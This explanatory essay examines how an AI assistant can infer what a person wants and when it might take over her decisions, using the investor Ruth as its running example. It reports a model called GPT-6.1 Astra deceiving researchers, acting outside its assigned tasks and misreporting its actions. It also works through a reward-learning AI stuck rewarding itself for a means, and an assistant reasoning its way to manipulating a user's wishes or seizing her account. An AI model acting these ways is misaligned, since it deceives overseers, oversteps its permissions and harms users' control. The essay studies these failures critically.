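The observer sees a person's policy π and wants to infer the person's reward function R. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore what the person wants and output that policy anyway.

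Ruth keeps her account although it costs her about $92,400. Perhaps she values control at more than that and chooses rationally. Perhaps she values only money and has a bias toward keeping decisions. Or perhaps she wants to be poor and powerless, and always picks the option she likes least. Nobody would believe the last explanation, but all three predict the same behaviour. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the proof assumes the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

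Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. If we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, the simplest ones here are absurd, such as that Ruth wants nothing and just behaves as she does, or that she wants whatever she does. A believable explanation has to describe her biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue informally that such details make the believable explanation longer. They also prove that reversing all of a person's wants, along with the planner, adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish Ruth's wishes from their exact opposites.

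Ruth's friends would still reject the idea that she wants to be poor. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can judge each other's wishes because they share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. An AI would need some of these assumptions too, but people don't agree on all of them. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour differently, and after hearing an argument, some people change their minds about which gamble it is rational to choose.

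Testing whether Ruth's control premium fades once deciding stops being useful also depends on such assumptions, because the premium could persist out of habit, or fade even if she had valued control for its own sake.

Looking inside the person might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand who decides to match Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Someone who could read her reasoning like a computer program could tell which, provided the program's labels were accurate. But brains have no labels, so even if Cockburn and colleagues are right that Ruth's brain amplifies good results that follow a free choice, somebody still has to decide whether the amplification is part of what she wants or an error in how she pursues it.

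### What tests and questions can add

Economists have a similar problem when they try to work out both what people want and what they believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices don't reveal both without further assumptions. But if we know what someone wants, we can sometimes infer her beliefs. For instance, if a serving player cares only about winning the game, her choices show what she expects to work. Some of the experiments on control premiums did the reverse, using people's stated beliefs about the odds to work out what they wanted.

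*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites research in which AI systems inferred people's goals better with an explicit model of human irrationality than by assuming people were rational. People who are still learning are harder to interpret. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), if all we know about a learner is that her choices improve in the long run, we can infer which action she prefers in each situation but nothing general about how much she prefers it.

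Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied whether an AI can tell a biased person from an unbiased one. Suppose Ben's favourite fund beats the market in half of all years, and he correctly remembers every good year but also remembers a fifth of the bad years as good. To him, the fund seems to succeed this often:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

Ben will make the same choices as an unbiased investor whose fund really beats the market in 60% of years, if both start with the same expectations and learn in the same way. An observer who sees only their choices can only guess which of them is biased. Ben's assistant has an advantage over the observer in the proof because it can also see his returns, but it has no such record of how well his friendships or career have turned out.

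Biechy and colleagues show that an AI can detect confirmation bias by making a person's chosen option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while someone who explains away bad news sticks with it. The test would miss the bias of someone who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, because that person would respond to a run of failures like anyone else. Testing Ben this way would also mean deliberately spoiling his investments to find out whether he is fit to manage them.

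Asking is gentler, and it is more useful for Ruth, whose beliefs about her returns are accurate. Her answer is also behaviour, so an assistant that trusts it makes a normative assumption. People make the same assumption about each other every day, and Ruth can correct the assistant if it misunderstands her.

### Treating a means as an end

An AI that can't tell people's ends from their means may reward itself for the means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with an assistant that sees its user choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook more vegetables if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she is eating vegetables only for her health.

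Their main example has three states. The AI spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach an instrumental state, where the reward is −1, and then a terminal state, where the reward is a large number M. At each step the AI chooses whether to move or stay. If it chooses to move from the common state, it reaches the instrumental state with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. If it chooses to move from the instrumental state, it always reaches the terminal state, and from there it returns to the common state.

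Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1/100. An AI that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two. It earns 99 over 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step. The worst it can do is stay in the instrumental state forever and earn −1 a step.

The instrumental state is unpleasant but valuable, because it leads to the terminal state. Marklund and colleagues write V* for the value of a state, which counts the rewards the AI can expect from then on, compared with its long-run average. A learned reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if it mixes the true reward r with V*:

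a × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V*

Here β is the degree of conflation, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. The numbers a and k only change the scale, and a is positive. With the figures above, and with the value of the common state set to 0, a conflation of 3% has this effect:

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
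| Terminal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

The learned reward is almost right for the terminal state but mildly positive for the instrumental state. An AI that keeps moving earns about 1.00 a step in learned reward, while one that stays in the instrumental state earns 1.94 a step. The AI therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 a step. In this example, any conflation above about 2% is enough to keep it there.

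The main theorem generalises this result. However small the degree of conflation, an AI that maximises the learned reward will get the worst possible true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

A common way of training AI can cause conflation. People compare short sequences of events, and the training method assumes they prefer the sequence with more reward in it. But people also consider where a sequence leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and judge them partly by the value of the state they lead to, the method learns value instead of reward, which is complete conflation. If ε is 1/100, an AI trained this way gets stuck when M is greater than about 1.01.

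Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb a ladder to get a key and finish the level. Researchers trained an AI on a reward function learned from people, and it climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

In a version of the example about control, Ruth's assistant looks for good investments, asks her to decide on each one and then buys it. Each decision takes her a dull evening, and her pension needs the purchases. If the assistant has learned to treat her deciding as slightly good in itself, it may keep sending her comparisons and never buy anything. It would look very respectful of her control, but she wouldn't get the investments her decisions were for.

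Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only this three-state example and that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems. They expect trouble where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. Many decisions about money, health or work may fit this description. For example, most people retire only once, but they can keep reconsidering their retirement plans for years.

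### Treating an end as a means

If Ruth enjoyed no part of investing but still valued being the one who decides, the true reward in the instrumental state might be 2 instead of −1. Staying there would then give her 2 per step, while moving on would give her (2 + 100) / 102, or 1. The assistant that kept her deciding would be right, and one that assumed control was only a means would halve her reward by hurrying her through each decision.

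An AI that isn't sure whether a person values control as an end can consult her too often or take over decisions she wanted to make. Either mistake can be worse, depending on how much deciding is worth to her, but consulting too often is easier to discover because she will soon complain. If the AI takes over, she no longer makes the decisions that could show it was wrong, and she may adapt to the loss until she stops noticing it. The AI therefore has some reason to err toward consulting her, since it can still correct that mistake.

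### A rule for taking over

Suppose that taking over a decision would gain a person G, and that it would also cost her L if control were one of her terminal values. The AI gives that a probability of p. The expected benefit of taking over is:

(1 − p) × G + p × (G − L) = G − pL

So the AI should take over only when G is greater than pL.

For Ruth, G is about $92,400. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that she values control for its own sake, and that if she does, losing it would be as bad for her as losing $150,000. Then pL is $75,000, and taking the account has an expected benefit of $17,400. Under the rule, the assistant should take it, even though there is a 50% chance that doing so leaves her $57,600 worse off.

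That would be a poor decision if the assistant could ask Ruth first, which would take her a minute to answer. If she answered correctly, the assistant would take the account only when she didn't value control for its own sake, for an expected benefit of half of $92,400, or $46,200. That is $28,800 more than it could achieve without asking. Even if her answer were right only 80% of the time, following it would be worth about $31,200.

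A permanent takeover would have to be far more profitable than a reversible one to justify the risk. If the assistant takes the account for a year and then lets Ruth have it back, the most she can lose is a year of control. By the same figures, that loss is worth a twentieth of $150,000, or $7,500, while the year's better returns add about $4,200 to her pension. If the year shows her which arrangement she prefers, the trial has an expected benefit of about $44,600.

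The rule has several weaknesses. The probability p can't be estimated from behaviour alone, so it partly reflects the normative assumptions of whoever built the assistant. A company that profits from managing accounts has a reason to prefer a low figure. An extreme estimate can also outweigh every other consideration. If the AI sees even a one-in-a-billion chance that losing control is infinitely bad, it can never take over anything. If it expects an enormous gain, it will always take over.

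An assistant with a million users also needs to know why it is uncertain. If p is one half because half of its users value control for its own sake, it can ask each of them. But if nobody knows how to interpret the evidence about anyone, a wrong guess could harm all of them at once.

Some people would reject the rule altogether because it lets a large enough gain outweigh the loss of control. If Ruth has a right to manage her own savings, a helpful stranger may not take them just because she would end up richer. A defender of the rule could include this right in L, but then L would no longer measure only what Ruth wants. The rule is easier to accept as advice about what the assistant should offer her than as permission to act without her consent.

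### Does the AI decide better and share the person's aims?

Ruth's example assumes that her assistant is both skilled and faithful. The argument from redundancy depends on both assumptions, because a skilled delegate with unrelated aims does no better than chance, as with the camp sites.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better than its predecessor, especially at handling tasks without human help, but that in internal tests it acted outside its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) adds that it could fail to report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) attributes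 the news to the *Wall Street Journal*, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

So a model can become more capable without becoming a more faithful delegate. The case is also somewhat reassuring, because the tests found the problem before the public could use the model. But one case can't show how often tests miss such problems.

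Even a small doubt about the assistant can change what it should do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it doesn't share Ruth's aims and would leave her with half of what she could have earned herself, a loss of about $219,100. Its expected gain falls from $92,400 to:

0.9 × 92,400 − 0.1 × 219,100 ≈ 61,300

This is less than pL, which was $75,000, so the assistant should leave the account with her. It should do the same for any doubt above about 5.6%.

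Control is therefore useful as a safeguard whether or not it is also a terminal value. But Ruth doesn't need to pick every fund to have that safeguard. If she can dismiss the assistant and would notice a problem in time to limit her loss to a tenth, about $43,800, the expected gain rises back to about $78,800. That is enough to justify delegating, and she would also give up less because she would keep the final say.

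Ruth could notice a problem only if she had reliable information. If a delegate misreports what it has done, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, its user may not know that she should switch it off, even though she can. Ruth should get her statements directly from the bank, and developers who want people to delegate safely should make such independent checks easy.

This defence of control weakens as evidence accumulates that the AI is faithful. If almost no doubt remained, the only defence left would be that control is valuable for its own sake. Other researchers had argued that a robot that best served people's preferences shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, by the same reasoning, the robot would take control away from that person.

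### May an AI offer placebo controls?

A maker who accepts the argument from relief could give Ruth the fake "Approve" button. The button would take almost no effort to add, and the experiments on perceived control suggest it might calm her, at least until she found out it was fake.

Giving Ruth the fake button assumes that p is zero. If she wants actual control, the fake deprives her of it and hides the loss, so she can't object. It is also worse than no button if the assistant might not be trustworthy. A driver who doesn't know that her brakes have failed will drive as usual. Similarly, Ruth might keep some savings elsewhere if she knew that she couldn't stop the assistant's trades, but the fake button would remove her reason to do so.

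The best case for placebo controls involves people who can no longer use real ones. Some German nursing homes have put up fake bus stops for residents with dementia who want to go home. A resident sits and waits, grows calmer and often forgets that she wanted to leave. The alternatives may be a locked door or a dangerous walk. The fake stop replaces a freedom she can't safely have. Ruth can manage her own savings, so the argument doesn't carry over to her.

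She could also agree in advance to limited deception, as patients do when they join a placebo-controlled trial. But the deception may not be necessary. If she tends to panic when markets fall, the assistant could offer her a sell button that takes effect after a week, and tell her about the delay. That would calm her and protect her from a hasty sale while still giving her real control.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents on how their models should behave, and these largely rule out placebo controls. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should not tell even white lies and should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. It accepts that people may rely on Claude for a task as long as they would endorse this on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models not to mislead users and requires a model working independently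 to stay within limits that it and the user both understand. Under either document, an assistant could manage Ruth's account if she asked, but couldn't give her a fake button.

These statements describe what the companies want from their models, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a model can fall short of that.

### May an AI argue people out of the desire?

An assistant could instead try to persuade Ruth to stop wanting control. It could do this without saying anything false, by telling her about the $92,400, the pigeons and the possibility that her desire is a side effect of learning. Keeping this from her would also be disrespectful, since she might want to take it into account.

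The danger is that an AI can make its job easier by changing what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they really like them. They also show why an AI might manipulate people even if it doubted that the new wishes were genuine. Suppose the assistant can satisfy Ruth's present wishes to a level of 60 out of 100. It could persuade her to want only a cheerful monthly report, which it can supply perfectly, and this would lower the satisfaction of her present wishes only slightly, to 59.8. If the assistant sees a 1% chance that the new wish is the one that counts, it expects:

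0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8 ≈ 60.2

This is more than 60, so the assistant persuades her. It chooses which new wish to give her, so it can look for one that is very easy to satisfy.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an AI overrides someone's wishes when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves those wishes badly. This explains what is wrong with a manipulative advertisement. But we can apply the definition only if we already know what she wanted. It also counts failing to make her perfectly rational as an override, so an AI would always have a reason to improve people. They note that their mathematics doesn't yet include self-determination.

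A more practical approach is to look at how the AI tries to persuade. Ruth has little to complain about if she asked for the assistant's opinion, can check its facts, and hears how caring about control can protect her as well as its drawbacks. She has more to complain about if the assistant raises the subject only after a day when her shares fell. Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude has probably gone wrong if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the model from steering users toward its own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts.

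Accuracy may also suffer when developers try to make models persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom for a study published in *Science* in 2025. The methods that made the models more persuasive about political issues also tended to make them less accurate. An assistant trained to get people to delegate might become less accurate too.

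In 2025, Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published HumanAgencyBench, which tests whether AI assistants support people's ability to run their own lives, for example by asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and avoiding manipulating the user's values. They found low to moderate support overall, and a model that did well on one measure could do badly on another. Anthropic's models, for example, did best overall but worst at avoiding the manipulation of values.

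In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs or values, or leading them to act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. Some users asked Claude to write sensitive personal messages and apparently sent them unchanged. Users also tended to rate the more worrying conversations more highly. An AI trained to get high ratings could therefore learn to take over more of people's decisions, and their approval would look like evidence that they had never wanted to make those decisions themselves.

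### The dispute among AI leaders in November 2026

In late November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

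This applies the argument from redundancy to a case that suits it, because nearly everybody agrees that fewer deaths is the result that matters, and a bad driver also endangers other people. But when Ruth picks a poor fund, she alone bears the loss, and what counts as a good result depends partly on what she wants.

Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in favor of keeping people in charge. Dean Ball, who leads an OpenAI team on the future of society, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) had described his team's central question as how to restructure a free society to preserve individual rights and agency.

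Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published.

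Castro suggests that the leaders may disagree less than their language implies. Amodei's distinction resembles the one between picking every fund and keeping the final say, and his rivals are also building systems that complete tasks on their own. We also can't tell why someone wants to keep people in charge just from the fact that they want it. Someone who values control only as a safeguard and someone who values it for its own sake would both oppose a handover to an AI they couldn't yet trust. They would disagree only about an AI that had proved trustworthy. Mills also quotes Amodei as saying that there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, which gives some indication of his view on that question.
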